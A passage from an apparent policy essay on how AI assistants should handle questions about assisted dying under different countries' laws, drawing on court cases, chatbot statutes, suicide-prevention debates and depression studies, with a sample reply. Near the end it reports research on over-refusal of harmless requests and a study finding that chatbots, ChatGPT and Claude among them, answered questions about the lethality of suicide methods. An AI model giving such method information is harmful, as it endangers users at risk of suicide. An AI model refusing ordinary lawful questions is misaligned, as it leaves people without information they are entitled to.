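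One passage in the judgment poses a problem for tying answers to the user's location. On Carr's reading, the federal offences would have covered different conduct in different states, depending on what each state later legalised, which Abraham called "an implausible intent". For a user in Melbourne, an assistant that followed local law would have to follow both a law that permits assisted dying and another that restricts electronic communication about it.

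The conflict Abraham identified arises when a doctor tells a patient how to use the prescribed substance, which an assistant should never do anyway. She did not hold that every online discussion of assisted dying is a crime. The judgment also quotes officials who said in 2005 that "counsels" had a narrow meaning, covering encouragement to end one's life and advice or assistance directed at the act itself. The offences require intention and leave room for public debate. An assistant that listed Victoria's eligibility criteria and named the state's official contact service would probably be safe. Helping a user complete a request for assisted dying would be riskier, because a prosecutor might call it assistance directed at the death.

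The fine is 1,000 penalty units for each offence, about A$364,000, and courts can generally fine a company up to five times as much. Doctors and politicians have tried to change the law for years. In *Kate Chaney to reintroduce private members bill on VAD*, Chaney (2026) proposed an exception for anything lawfully done in good faith under a state or territory scheme. On 11 August the House of Representatives voted 74 to 12 to shut down debate on her bill. Go Gentle Australia's *'An issue of equity'* reports that five health ministers wrote to the federal government on 27 October to ask for a similar change. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese supports assisted dying but opposes using telehealth for it, according to InDaily's *A reluctant Albanese is under pressure over telehealth for VAD* (2026). The offences were unchanged at the start of November.

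### American cases and chatbot laws

Minnesota's courts have dealt most directly with whether words can count as assisting a suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to end their lives. Two of them, a man in England and a student in Canada, died. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court struck down the bans on "advising" and "encouraging" suicide for violating free speech, but upheld the ban on "assisting". It held that words alone can assist if they give a person what they need to act, as instructions on methods do, but that expressing a moral view or offering general comfort does not. A trial court then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the man's suicide.

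The ruling also applies to organisations. In 2015 a Minnesota jury convicted Final Exit Network, a right-to-die group, of assisting the suicide of a woman with chronic pain, and the court fined it $30,000. The group's volunteers had given her information and were with her when she died. An assistant that only explains who qualifies in Oregon neither instructs an individual on methods nor helps to carry out a plan, the two things that worried Minnesota's courts most.

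Newer laws regulate chatbots themselves. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly enough that some general assistants may qualify. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging suicide.

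SB 243 contains no exception for assisted dying, but California's End of Life Option Act provides that an assisted death under its terms is not suicide "for any purposes". A developer can therefore reasonably argue that an explanation of that Act isn't suicide content. The same argument failed in Australia because the federal parliament had never enacted such a provision. If a terminally ill Californian also says that they can't bear to go on, the safest course is to give both the referral and the explanation, since SB 243 doesn't make a referral a substitute for an answer.

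### Obstruction in France

A company could also be penalized for telling people too little. The assisted-dying bill that France's National Assembly passed in May 2025 included an offence of obstructing access to assisted dying or to information about it, punishable by up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. The offence would cover deliberately misleading people online about what the procedure involves. A developer would have to check whether a final law kept the offence and how it was worded.

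France already has a similar offence for abortion, which its Constitutional Council interpreted narrowly in 2017. The offence applies only to someone who claims expertise and misleads a person seeking information rather than an opinion. A chatbot that gave a French patient only a crisis line would be unhelpful but not misleading. One that falsely told her the law didn't allow assisted dying would come closer to committing the offence, though a prosecutor would still have to show that the company meant to mislead her.

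### How much exposure there is

As of December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged an AI company under the British, Canadian, Australian or Minnesotan offences. The families suing OpenAI have cited California's ban on aiding suicide, but their claims are civil and no court has decided them yet. Ofcom has opened at least one investigation into a chatbot provider, which SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* identifies as Novi, but it concerns access to pornography.

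Developers therefore have little case law to guide them, and a cautious lawyer might advise against answering at all. However, most of these offences require encouragement, practical assistance or instruction on methods, together with an intention to bring about a suicide. Developers have good legal reasons to prevent their assistants from doing any of these things in any country, but much weaker ones to withhold eligibility criteria or an official phone number, even in England.

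### The five cases

The woman in Toronto would get the full answer she was denied at the start. The assistant would explain the Track 1 procedure and tell her whom to contact, but it would not urge her to apply, because that would be wrong and against Canadian law.

The man in Manchester is the hard case because two countries' laws matter to him, but under this view the answer follows only the law where he lives. Applied strictly, the view would let the assistant explain the Suicide Act and mention that Switzerland allows assisted suicide, but not explain what the Swiss associations require.

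That is difficult to justify as deference to English law, which leaves him free to travel. The authorities have known for more than twenty years that people make the journey. Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, asked whether her husband would risk prosecution if he helped her travel, and in 2009 the Law Lords ordered the Director of Public Prosecutions to explain when he would prosecute. The Crown Prosecution Service then published its *Policy for Prosecutors in Respect of Cases of Encouraging or Assisting Suicide* (2010), and Parliament has never banned the journey. In effect, English law threatens those who help but leaves the traveller alone. An assistant that respected this could tell the man what Swiss law and the associations require, warn him about the risk to his wife, and decline to draft his application or book anything. He would then know nearly as much as a Swiss resident,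 though with less practical help. Supporters who accept this are allowing much more than "general information only". Those who don't accept it also have to answer the claim that people have a right to information about services abroad.

Under this view, the assistant could explain the Dutch criteria in full to the 27-year-old in Utrecht. Dutch law would determine what the assistant may explain, but it gives no guidance on how to talk to somebody whose illness may be producing the wish to die. Supporters would need to take that guidance from the prevention view.

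The view works rather well for the man in Texas. Telling him that Oregon requires a terminal illness is general information about a law, and it answers his question. Because Texas doesn't allow assisted dying, the assistant would then ask about his pain rather than list other countries that might accept him. People who think he is entitled to know about those countries will consider the omission a defect.

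If a user says they are tired of living and asks about medical assistance in dying (MAID) without saying where they live, this view cannot supply an answer. The assistant could ask for their location, but that would be a cold reply to someone who has just said they are tired of living, and it would suggest that the answer depends only on the country. The assistant should respond to the possible crisis first and treat the location as unknown.

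### Repressive laws

An assistant that follows local law on assisted dying might seem bound to follow it on everything else. Russia bans "propaganda" for homosexuality, and Uganda has made promoting it a crime. Critics ask why a company that should defer to English law on questions about Swiss clinics shouldn't also defer to Ugandan law and refuse to tell a gay teenager that nothing is wrong with him.

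Supporters who rely only on the company's legal risk can't give a good reason why it should obey the English law and resist the Ugandan one. Uganda can fine a company or arrest its staff as readily as England can, so a company that obeys only to avoid punishment has the same reason to obey both. It could leave Uganda, or tell users that it has left something out, as OpenAI's rules require when a law forces an omission. But those steps only limit the harm of obeying a bad law and don't justify treating the two laws differently.

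The democratic argument for following local law supports deference only to legitimate law. A government that jails its opponents can't claim that its citizens have settled anything by fair procedures. But an elected majority can also persecute people, so supporters need a second condition, that the law must respect basic rights. A developer that decides which laws meet this condition is making the kind of moral judgement that deference was supposed to leave to others.

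International human-rights law can replace some of that judgement. The European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on assisted suicide in 2002 and Hungary's in 2024. In 2022 it also held that Belgium could lawfully permit the euthanasia of a woman with depression, although it faulted Belgium's review of her case. The court thus lets countries permit or prohibit assisted dying, within limits. But in 2017 it held that Russia's propaganda law violated free expression. A developer could follow local law where human-rights courts leave countries a real choice, and refuse where they have found a violation.

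Some disputes remain even with that standard. The United Nations disability committee considers Canada's Track 2 discriminatory, and many disabled Canadians agree, so they see the law that permits assisted dying as the repressive one. A company that explains Track 2 because Parliament enacted it is relying on a majority's decision about a minority who say it puts their lives at risk. Supporters of the view can reply that Canadian courts and elections are better places to resolve this than a company's policy team, and I think that reply is right but incomplete.

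## The view that everyone should get the same information

Supporters of this view think an assistant should take the law into account in what it says but never withhold an answer because of it. Anyone who asked about an assisted death in Switzerland would get the same account of who qualifies there, and an explanation of what their own country's law means for them and for anyone who helps them. The man in Manchester would learn considerably more than he would if the answer followed local law, while the woman in Toronto and the 27-year-old in Utrecht would learn much the same facts, because assisted dying is lawful where they live.

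### A worked answer

Suppose he writes that he has Parkinson's disease and wants to know about going to Switzerland. A conditional answer could read:

> I'm sorry you're facing this. In Switzerland, assisted suicide is legal unless the helper acts for selfish reasons. You wouldn't have to be dying, but you'd need mental capacity, the agreement of a Swiss doctor, and an association that accepts people from abroad, such as Dignitas. As of December 2026, helping someone end their life is a crime in England. You can travel without breaking the law, but anyone who helps you, even by booking flights, could face prosecution. Prosecutors take compassion into account, but they won't promise in advance not to prosecute. Your Parkinson's nurse can talk through symptoms, palliative care and your right to refuse treatment. What has brought this up now? If you ever feel unsafe, Samaritans answer on 116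 123 at any hour.

The answer leaves out the means of death and any offer to help with an application, and it neither recommends the journey nor argues against it.

His interest in Switzerland doesn't depend much on what Parliament does. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026), the bill that MPs rejected in September was intended to end such journeys, but it covered only people with less than six months to live. Stephen Sedley, a retired Court of Appeal judge who has Parkinson's himself, had already criticised that limit in an essay quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Conviction of doctor under assisted suicide prohibition not in breach of Convention* (2022). He argues that it reduces assisted suicide to a right to an accelerated death and does nothing for people whose suffering has no end in sight.

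Supporters need a rule for which places to include, and a workable one is to cover any place the user names and any place where a helper would act. If the same man wrote from Zürich, the assistant would leave out the warning about English law. If he wrote from Budapest, the warning would have to be stronger, because Hungary's criminal ban also covers assisted suicide abroad, as the European Court of Human Rights noted in *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary*. If he gave no location, the assistant could say that helping someone to travel is a crime in some countries and that he should check. The account of Swiss law would stay the same in every case, whereas location gating would shorten or remove it.

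The rule also keeps the answer short. Jersey and the Isle of Man have approved assisted dying laws that were awaiting royal assent in September, according to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*, and Scotland's parliament rejected a bill earlier in the year. Both islands' laws are for residents, so the assistant can leave them out unless the man in Manchester asks, perhaps because he has heard about the Isle of Man and wonders if it would be easier to reach than Zürich.

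### Why a border shouldn't matter

If a fact about Swiss law is safe to give a reader in Zürich, it is also safe to give a reader in Manchester. Anyone who wants to withhold it in Manchester needs a reason to do with the reader, such as a risk of suicide, and the same reason would apply to a reader in Zürich. Its truth in both places doesn't settle whether an assistant should give it, since instructions for a method of suicide can also be true, and supporters of this view would withhold those everywhere.

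The facts are also public, and not only on health ministries' websites. In February 2024 the House of Commons health committee published a report on assisted dying that described the law in several other countries, so MPs have already given people in Manchester some of the information that an assistant that restricts answers by location would withhold. Critics can reply that an assistant does little harm by leaving out facts that people can find in a few minutes.

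Supporters answer that some people can find the information in a few minutes and others can't. A retired solicitor will get to the Dignitas website without help, but a man with a severe tremor, limited English and nobody to ask may not, and his GP's professional guidance rules out advising him on it. Restricting answers by location also doesn't stop people who know how to use a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. The restriction therefore mainly affects people with the fewest other sources of information.

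Equal information would not give everyone equal access to an assisted death. In 2017 the campaign group Dignity in Dying estimated that a death at Dignitas cost British people about £10,000 on average. Some patients are also too ill to fly. For a patient who can't pay or travel, an accurate answer may only take away hope. Supporters of equal information think the patient is still better off knowing, because knowing lets them focus on the care available at home. That is plausible, but it rests on a view about respecting people rather than on evidence that informed patients fare better.

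Another argument is that refusing to answer favors one side. Whether people should be able to travel for an assisted death is a contested moral question, and OpenAI's own rule for such questions is to stay neutral and describe the law. An assistant that discusses Swiss taxes and schools but not Swiss assisted suicide conveys disapproval. Opponents can make a similar complaint that a fluent, helpful answer might make the journey sound ordinary. Neutrality alone therefore doesn't justify either refusing or answering.

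### Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland

Courts in Europe and the United States have ruled on whether a government may stop people from learning about a medical service that is lawful elsewhere. The two leading cases concerned abortion.

In 1983 Irish voters approved a constitutional amendment protecting the right to life of the unborn. Two non-profit organisations, Open Door Counselling and the Dublin Well Woman Centre, gave pregnant women non-directive counselling, which explained the options without recommending one. If a woman wanted to consider abortion further, the organisations referred her to a clinic in Great Britain that they had inspected, and Dublin Well Woman sometimes arranged her travel.

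An anti-abortion group, the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, sued both organisations in 1985. In March 1988 Ireland's Supreme Court permanently barred them from helping women to travel abroad for abortions by referring them to a clinic, booking the journey or giving them a clinic's name, location and contact details. The chief justice, Thomas Finlay, thought it made no difference that the counsellors did not encourage women to have abortions, because giving a woman a clinic's address and telephone number was "knowingly helping her to attain her objective". Open Door had no assets and closed.

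The organisations challenged only the ban on information, not the ban on referrals and travel arrangements. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), the judges held by 15 votes to 8 that this ban violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". They accepted that Ireland was pursuing a legitimate aim, the protection of morals, and that countries have wide discretion in such matters. But they found the ban disproportionate, for these reasons:

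- It was perpetual and covered every pregnant woman, whatever her age, her health or her reasons for seeking advice.
- Irish law did not make it a crime to travel for an abortion, and the clinics were lawful where they operated.
- The counsellors did not advocate abortion. Each woman made her own decision, and some surely decided against it.
- Women could already find the information in magazines and telephone directories, and well over 3,500 a year were still going to Britain for abortions.
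- The ban put women's health at risk by delaying abortions and discouraging aftercare, and it may have done most harm to women with less education or fewer resources.

Supporters of equal information rely most on the point about education and resources, because it applies almost unchanged to location gating.

The dissenting judges raised objections that are also relevant to chatbots. Judge Cremona stressed that the Irish people had chosen their policy in a referendum. Judge Matscher thought a specialised advice service differed considerably from an advertisement in an imported magazine. Other dissenters asked whether, if neighbouring countries legalised drugs, the court would protect groups that promoted trips there to take them. Ireland's High Court lifted the order against Dublin Well Woman in June 1995, according to the legal research site Lexploria.

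European trade law gave less protection. The European Court of Human Rights noted a 1991 European Court of Justice case about Irish students who printed details of abortion clinics in their publications. The Court of Justice ruled that lawful abortion is a service under European law, but found the students' link to the clinics too tenuous for the rules on free movement of services to protect them. An AI developer with no ties to any clinic would probably be in the same position and have to rely on freedom of expression.

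### Bigelow v. Virginia

The American case is closer to the situation of the man in Texas. In February 1971 the *Virginia Weekly*, a newspaper in Charlottesville, ran an advertisement for a New York organisation that arranged abortions. It included the words "Abortions are now legal in New York. There are no residency requirements." A court fined the managing editor, Jeffrey Bigelow, $500 under a nineteenth-century Virginia law against encouraging abortion through any publication, but suspended $350 of the fine.

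In *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Bigelow's conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that the advertisement contained facts of public interest, including for readers who were merely curious about New York's law or wanted to reform Virginia's. Virginia had no power over New York's clinics and could not stop its residents from going there, and its lawyers conceded that it could not prosecute them for the trip. Blackmun therefore gave "little, if any, weight" to the state's interest in shielding residents from information about the clinics. He added that Virginia could publish its own information to help them make a better-informed decision.

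Nobody claimed that the advertisement was deceptive, that the service was illegal in New York or that the advertisement furthered a crime in Virginia, and the majority didn't decide what would follow if any of these had been true. Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Byron White, dissented. He considered the advertisement an ordinary commercial offer and argued that the majority's reasoning would equally protect advertisements in Virginia for a Ponzi scheme run from New York. The decision laid the groundwork for modern American commercial speech law, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Bigelow v. Virginia*.

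### Where the comparison with assisted dying fails

Both rulings restrain governments, so a company that chooses not to discuss assisted dying in Switzerland violates neither the European Convention nor the First Amendment. The cases could help a developer that wanted to answer and faced a ban, but they give the man in Manchester no legal claim to an answer. Supporters can use the judges' reasons in a moral argument, but they have to defend those reasons on their merits.

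The criminal law also differs. In Ireland, neither the journey nor the counselling was a crime, so the European judges rejected the government's claim that its ban helped to prevent crime. An English relative who books the flights may be committing an offence, so the British government could make that claim more credibly. The worked answer therefore warns about the relative's legal risk and offers no help with the journey.

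The *Bigelow* decision has also lost some of its legal support. Blackmun mentioned that abortion involved constitutional interests, but the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and it held in 1997 that there is no constitutional right to assisted suicide. The reasoning about travel and truthful information can hold without either right, and the justices agreed with Virginia that the case was about free speech, not abortion. Still, a court might now give a state more latitude.

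The biggest difference is who the restriction is meant to protect. Ireland wanted to protect the unborn from a decision the reader might make, whereas a government that restricted information about assisted dying would want to protect the readers themselves, some of whom may be suicidal.

The European Court of Human Rights considered that kind of protection in *Lings v. Denmark* (2022). Danish courts had convicted a retired doctor of assisting two suicides and attempting to assist a third, and had given him a suspended sentence of 60 days. He claimed he had given only general advice. The court unanimously found no violation of his freedom of expression and said that *Open Door* "differed significantly" from his case. Denmark had left him free to publish general information and had punished him for helping three particular people. The court also found no support in its earlier cases for a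 right to information or assistance beyond general information about suicide.

In one of the three cases, he had only given advice, based on material he could lawfully publish. According to UK Human Rights Blog, two of the five judges on Denmark's Supreme Court would have acquitted him on that count, partly because of *Open Door*. The other three thought that advice addressed to one woman was more likely to strengthen her wish to die than a general publication was.

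A chatbot's reply also goes to one person, which makes it uncomfortably similar to the advice in *Lings*. But the doctor in that case advised people on how to die, while the worked answer explains the conditions for a lawful procedure and leaves out the means. The man in Manchester also gets the same facts as anyone else who asks his question, so the answer resembles published information more than personal advice. This becomes less true as a conversation goes on. If he described his symptoms and asked how to present them to a Swiss doctor, the reply would be personal advice.

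### Who holds the view

Free-expression groups have defended the general principle. American Civil Liberties Union lawyers represented Bigelow, and ARTICLE 19 submitted written comments in *Open Door*. ARTICLE 19 is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects the right to seek and receive information across frontiers.

Right-to-die organisations have mostly campaigned on the law itself. Dignity in Dying and My Death, My Decision want to change it in England, and Go Gentle Australia wants doctors to be able to discuss assisted dying by phone and video. Sedley distinguishes encouraging a suicide from assisting one, and thinks English law is wrong not to separate them. His distinction suits the case for equal information, because a supporter could accept a strict ban on encouragement and still want the assistant to explain Swiss law.

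In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest to measure over-refusal, the tendency of models to reject harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts, many of them worded like dangerous ones, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. The researchers argue that a well-calibrated model should answer all of them. A model might also refuse the question from the woman in Toronto, since it sounds more alarming than it is.

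None of these positions is about what a chatbot should say on assisted dying, so applying them to that question is an inference. A group could campaign for legal assisted dying and still not want chatbots to discuss it, and a critic of over-refusal could make an exception for any topic close to suicide.

### The man in Texas and the message with no location

With the man in Texas, the assistant would begin as it would under the local-law view, by explaining why Oregon would turn him down and asking about his pain. *Bigelow* is most useful here because, from one of the sentences the court protected, readers in one state could learn that another had no residency requirement, and Oregon now has none either.

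Whether the assistant should also tell him about Switzerland, where the law doesn't exclude people with chronic pain, is harder to decide. If it covers only the places he mentions, a better-informed man who asks about Switzerland will learn more than he does, and supporters object to that kind of inequality. But covering every country that might accept him would mean giving a disappointed man in pain a list of other places where he could die. The narrower rule is easier to defend, but it gives equal access only to people who already know what to ask.

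Supporters of this view have an advantage over those who would follow local law when answering the user who is tired of living, because they can give a conditional answer without knowing where the user is. The assistant could explain what MAID means in Canada and in the United States, and that being tired of living is not enough to qualify in either country. However, if everyone must get the same information, the assistant would also have to explain whom to contact and what assessors look for, right after the user has written something that may be a sign of suicidal intent. A person in despair could use that information to decide what to tell the assessors.

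### A patient and a person in crisis

Critics conclude that one answer can't suit both a patient and a person in crisis. Supporters reply that an assistant should give both the same facts but can vary its tone and care. For example, a good nurse gives a frightened patient the same diagnosis as a calm one, but may take longer to explain it and stop to ask how they are.

With the user who is tired of living, the assistant therefore first asks directly about suicide, offers a crisis line and waits for a reply. If the user has advanced cancer and is asking about a lawful procedure in Canada, they would get the same account as the woman in Toronto. If the user is not ill, the most useful fact may be that clinicians would not approve a request based on being tired of living.

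The reply works only if "the same information" means what a person can learn over a whole conversation, not in each message. Even then, supporters have to say when the assistant should give the postponed facts, because an assistant that kept returning to the user's safety would in effect be refusing. One reasonable point is when the user has answered the question about suicide, shows no sign of immediate danger and asks again.

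Some users will answer that they are suicidal and still want to know how to apply. Equal treatment even then would mean explaining the application process to someone who has just said they might kill themselves. Withholding the explanation until the immediate danger has passed is more defensible. Supporters who accept this exception agree with the prevention view about people in an evident crisis, but disagree with it about how much evidence an assistant needs before it withholds anything. They also rely on the assistant to tell the message from the user who is tired of living apart from the one from the woman in Toronto.

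## Can a considered request be told apart from a suicidal crisis in text?

The prevention view assumes that an assistant can't tell a patient making a considered request from a person in a suicidal crisis, while the other two views work only if it can, at least roughly. Suicide-prevention experts disagree about whether the two kinds of request differ at all, and clinicians who think they do rarely rely on a single conversation to tell them apart.

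### The dispute among suicide-prevention experts

In August 2017 the board of the American Association of Suicidology, which works on suicide prevention, declared that suicide is not the same as physician aid in dying. Its *Statement Clarifying the Distinction Between “Suicide” and “Physician Aid in Dying”* lists 15 differences. A terminally ill patient typically wants to live but can't, whereas a suicidal person could go on living but is in psychological pain and can't see that things may change. The patient often feels closer to family as death approaches, while the suicidal person feels alone. Some suicidal people decide shortly before they act, but American aid-in-dying laws at the time made every patient wait.

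Many of these points describe a legal process rather than a state of mind. By the time of a lawful death in Oregon, two doctors have confirmed the prognosis, someone has explained hospice care, and a psychiatrist or psychologist has seen the patient if either doctor was worried. None of this has happened when a person first types a question to a chatbot. The AAS could therefore be right about those deaths and still give little help in telling a considered request from a suicidal crisis in a first message.

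The AAS also allowed in its statement that some requests from terminally ill people may be closer to ordinary suicidality, and thought that suicide prevention and treatment for depression might well have a role in those cases. Battin (2019) describes the drafting in *Development of the AAS Statement on “Suicide” and “Physician Aid in Dying”*. Eight members who had shown an interest in the subject wrote the first drafts, and Battin, a philosopher, combined them. Five experts who seemed likely to object then commented, as did the editor of the association's journal. Nobody rejected the statement outright, but some contributors said afterwards that they didn't fully support it. Battin concludes, though this isn't in the statement, that a suicide-prevention worker has no professional duty to try to prevent a clear, legal case of aid in dying.

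Disability activists protested at the association's next annual conference. One of them, Meghan Schrader, points out in an article reproduced in Not Dead Yet's *Good Old News* that a Quebec court cited the statement, which was about terminal illness, when it opened assisted dying in 2019 to disabled people who were not close to death. The philosophers Szabat and Piasecki (2023) also object, arguing in *What is Wrong with the American Association of Suicidology Statement?* that the distinction depends on questionable standards of objectivity and rationality.

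The American Association of Suicidology (AAS) withdrew the statement on 24 February 2023. Schrader believes it had understood the damage, but its *AAS Update on Physician Assisted Death Previous Statement* (2023) mentions only a general review of its positions and a task force that would decide on any future one. The AAS has since returned to much the same wording. In August 2026, its page *Medical Assistance in Dying* again called assisted dying and suicide "conceptually, medically, and legally different phenomena", with an undetermined amount of overlap. The page doesn't mention the task force. Its claim covers only dying patients, so it doesn't support treating a psychiatric request as separate from suicide.

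The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP, 2025) sees "a strong potential for overlap or equivalence" between assisted dying and suicide, particularly when the person is not near death. It wants everyone who expresses a wish to die to get the same quality of help, whether or not they are eligible for an assisted death. It opposes access for mental illness alone because nobody can reliably predict which patients will recover. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that it had begun working with IASP on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide.

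The two associations differ less in the case of the woman in Toronto than their language suggests. IASP objects to encouraging anyone to seek death, but its statement doesn't call for withholding information about the law from people who ask. An assistant could explain how to apply for MAID and also ask what is hardest for her right now, as a good palliative care nurse probably would. IASP's principles would not allow it to skip that question merely because she qualifies.

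### Depression among people who ask

If people who ask about assisted dying were hardly ever depressed, an assistant could usually take the request at face value. Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2008) tested this in *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying*, recruiting 58 people in Oregon, mostly with cancer or ALS, who had either asked a doctor for aid in dying or contacted an organisation that helps people obtain it. A psychologist assessed each person at home with a standard diagnostic interview and questionnaires on depression, anxiety and hopelessness. Because knowing that a patient wants to die could influence a diagnosis, a psychiatrist also listened to recordings of the interviews, mixed with recordings of terminally ill people who had made no such request. The psychiatrist was not told which were which.

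Fifteen of the 58, about one in four, met the criteria for depression. Seven of the fifteen said it had played no part in their request, and six said it had influenced them somewhat or strongly. The researchers offered all fifteen help in arranging counselling, and one accepted.

By the end of the study 42 participants had died, 18 of them after receiving a prescription. Three of the 18 were depressed at the interview, and all three took the prescribed drugs within two months. No mental health professional had seen any of them before the study. One was later treated, and a psychiatrist recorded that her depression had lifted before she died. The other two may have been ineligible, although the law disqualifies a depressed patient only if the depression impairs their judgement.

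The study was small, and only 28% of the eligible clients whom the organisation told about it took part. Still, the results don't seem to fully support either side. Most people who asked were not depressed, but the safeguards appear to have missed some who were.

In a finding that closely matches the AAS's description of patients, participants who got a prescription averaged 1.5 on a scale from 0 (a wish to live as long as possible) to 10 (a strong desire to die soon), while those who died without one averaged 4.7. Many people seem to want the option of an assisted death more than they want to die. *Panelists Weigh Legal, Ethical Limits of Medical Aid in Dying* (Jeremias, 2026) reports that nearly a third of Oregon patients who obtain the medication never take it, which experts attribute to the comfort of having it available. A model that takes "How do I apply?" to mean "I want to die now"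 will therefore often be wrong.

Rates of depression depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Ganzini and colleagues cite a study of 200 terminally ill cancer inpatients, in which 59% of those with a serious and persistent desire to die had a depressive syndrome, compared with 8% of the rest. People who have contacted a doctor or an organisation are a more select group. Someone typing a first question to a chatbot could belong to either group, so Oregon's one-in-four rate of depression may not apply to them.

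Newer research shows that single words are a poor way to tell the groups apart. *Characteristics and outcomes of peer consultations for assisted dying request assessments*, a 2023 survey of doctors, covered requests on which they had consulted a colleague. When depression was among the patient's reasons, 59.5% of the consultations led to an assisted death, against 81.1% when it was not. When weakness or tiredness was among the reasons, 85.2% did, against 74.6% when it was not. A patient with advanced cancer who reports being tired is describing a symptom, but the phrase "tired of living" is a warning sign in almost anyone.

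"I don't want to be a burden" is just as ambiguous. Feeling like a burden is central to a leading psychological theory of suicide, but seriously ill people also say it very often. In the same survey, requests made mainly for this reason led to an assisted death less often than others (63.0% against 82.0%). In a study of 279 cancer patients presented at the *40th Annual CAPO Conference*, a Canadian meeting on the psychology of cancer, fear of death was correlated with both feeling like a burden and depressive symptoms. Among the 35 patients who had asked for MAID, it was correlated with feeling like a burden but not with depressive symptoms. With so few people, this only hints that distress takes a different form in those who ask.

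### Dutch psychiatric requests

The case of the 27-year-old in Utrecht is harder because depression is the reason for the request, not just a possible influence on it. Dorothea Touwen, a Dutch medical ethicist who accepts euthanasia for some psychiatric patients, said in Undark's *The Pursuit of Death on Psychiatric Grounds* (2025) that there is always the question of whether the wish to die is a symptom of the disease.

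*Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering*, a 2022 Dutch review, estimates that doctors in the Netherlands turn down about 95% of requests for assisted dying on psychiatric grounds. In *Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People*, Schweren, Rasing and colleagues (2025) examined the files of everyone under 24 who applied to the Expertisecentrum Euthanasie on psychiatric grounds between 2012 and mid-2021 and whose case had closed by the end of 2022. There were 397 applications from 353 people.

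| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The patient withdrew | 188 | 47% |
| The centre rejected the application | 178 | 45% |
| Suicide during the process | 17 | 4% |
| Assisted death | 12 | 3% |

More of these young people died by suicide while their application was open than had an assisted death. On average, the suicides happened about two years after the person applied. Supporters of the prevention view can fairly cite this as evidence that people who apply still need suicide prevention. But it's unclear from these figures whether applying raised or lowered anyone's risk, because the study didn't include similar patients who never applied.

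The 12 who had an assisted death had also been suicidal in the past, and 11 of them had attempted suicide before applying. They had long treatment histories, and some had tried electroconvulsive therapy. A model that sorted young psychiatric patients into either "considered" or "suicidal" would misdescribe these patients, because an application can be sincere, persistent and eventually successful even when the applicant is at high risk of suicide on the day they write it.

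A careful reader may still be able to notice a difference. Schweren and colleagues cite interviews in which patients with a lasting wish to die called that wish stable and well considered, but described their suicidality as a loss of control and a feeling of being trapped. People can express that difference in writing, though they can also learn which words get a better answer. The same person can also feel both within a week, so an assistant would have to keep assessing what the person says rather than decide from the first message.

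These patients were younger than the user in Utrecht, and the acceptance rate among Dutch adults is higher than 3%. But the user faces a similar process, so an accurate answer should say that most psychiatric requests don't succeed and that an assessment can take years.

### How clinicians assess capacity

A widely used approach, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in the 1980s, divides decision-making capacity into four abilities. Applied to assisted dying, an assessor would check whether the patient can:

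- understand the diagnosis, the alternatives and what the procedure does, and explain them in their own words
- appreciate that these facts apply to them personally
- reason about the options in a way that fits their own values
- express a choice and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

A test of factual knowledge would miss much of the effect of depression. A depressed patient may accept that a treatment helps most people and still feel certain that it can't help them. This problem with appreciation is hard to distinguish from an accurate judgement by somebody for whom several treatments have already failed. *A Qualitative Study of Suffering and Depression in Patients with Advanced Cancer Requesting MAiD* (Aguiar, Panjwani, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) suggests that depression can distort people's predictions of how they will feel. It is based on interviews with ten patients,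 three of whom had moderate or severe depressive symptoms, so it can explore this idea but can't measure how common the distortion is.

A diagnosis of depression doesn't by itself mean a patient lacks capacity, and experts disagree about how much weight to give it. Ganzini and colleagues cite a survey of 290 American forensic psychiatrists in which 58% thought major depression should automatically disqualify someone from assisted suicide. In another survey, only 6% of 321 Oregon psychiatrists were very confident they could tell in a single evaluation whether a mental disorder was impairing a patient's judgement. Those psychiatrists were imagining an evaluation in person, where they could question and examine the patient.

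By waiting and meeting a patient again, an assessor can see changes that a single conversation can't show. A suicidal mood may pass, a relative who did most of the talking may stay at home the next time, and treatment may change the patient's mind. At the Oregon patient's first interview, nobody could have known that her wish for an assisted death would outlast her depression, which lifted before she died.

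Dutch psychiatric assessments go furthest in testing whether a request is considered. The requirement to consult an independent psychiatrist dates from a 1994 Supreme Court ruling, according to *Organ donation after euthanasia for psychiatric suffering*, a case report. At the Expertisecentrum, an applicant supplies full medical records, then sees a psychiatrist for screening. The full assessment follows, usually after a wait, and the centre may ask the patient to try further treatment before it decides. Among the 12 young people who had an assisted death, the median time from application to death was 41 months.

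An assistant usually lacks medical records, an examination and a second opinion. However, some people tell a chatbot things they hide from their doctor, and a product that remembers earlier conversations may have months of them to draw on. That could make it better than a clinician at noticing a change in someone's mood, but it doesn't let the assistant check whether what the person has written is true.

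### What the chatbot tests measured

The RAND study by McBain and colleagues comes closest to comparing chatbots with clinicians' judgement. Clinicians rated each question from 1 to 5 for how likely someone was to use the answer to enable a suicide. All three chatbots declined the riskiest questions, but for the rest, the ratings predicted little about how ChatGPT replied. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT directly answered 73% of low-risk questions and 78% of high-risk ones. ChatGPT and Claude also tended to answer factual questions about the lethality of methods.

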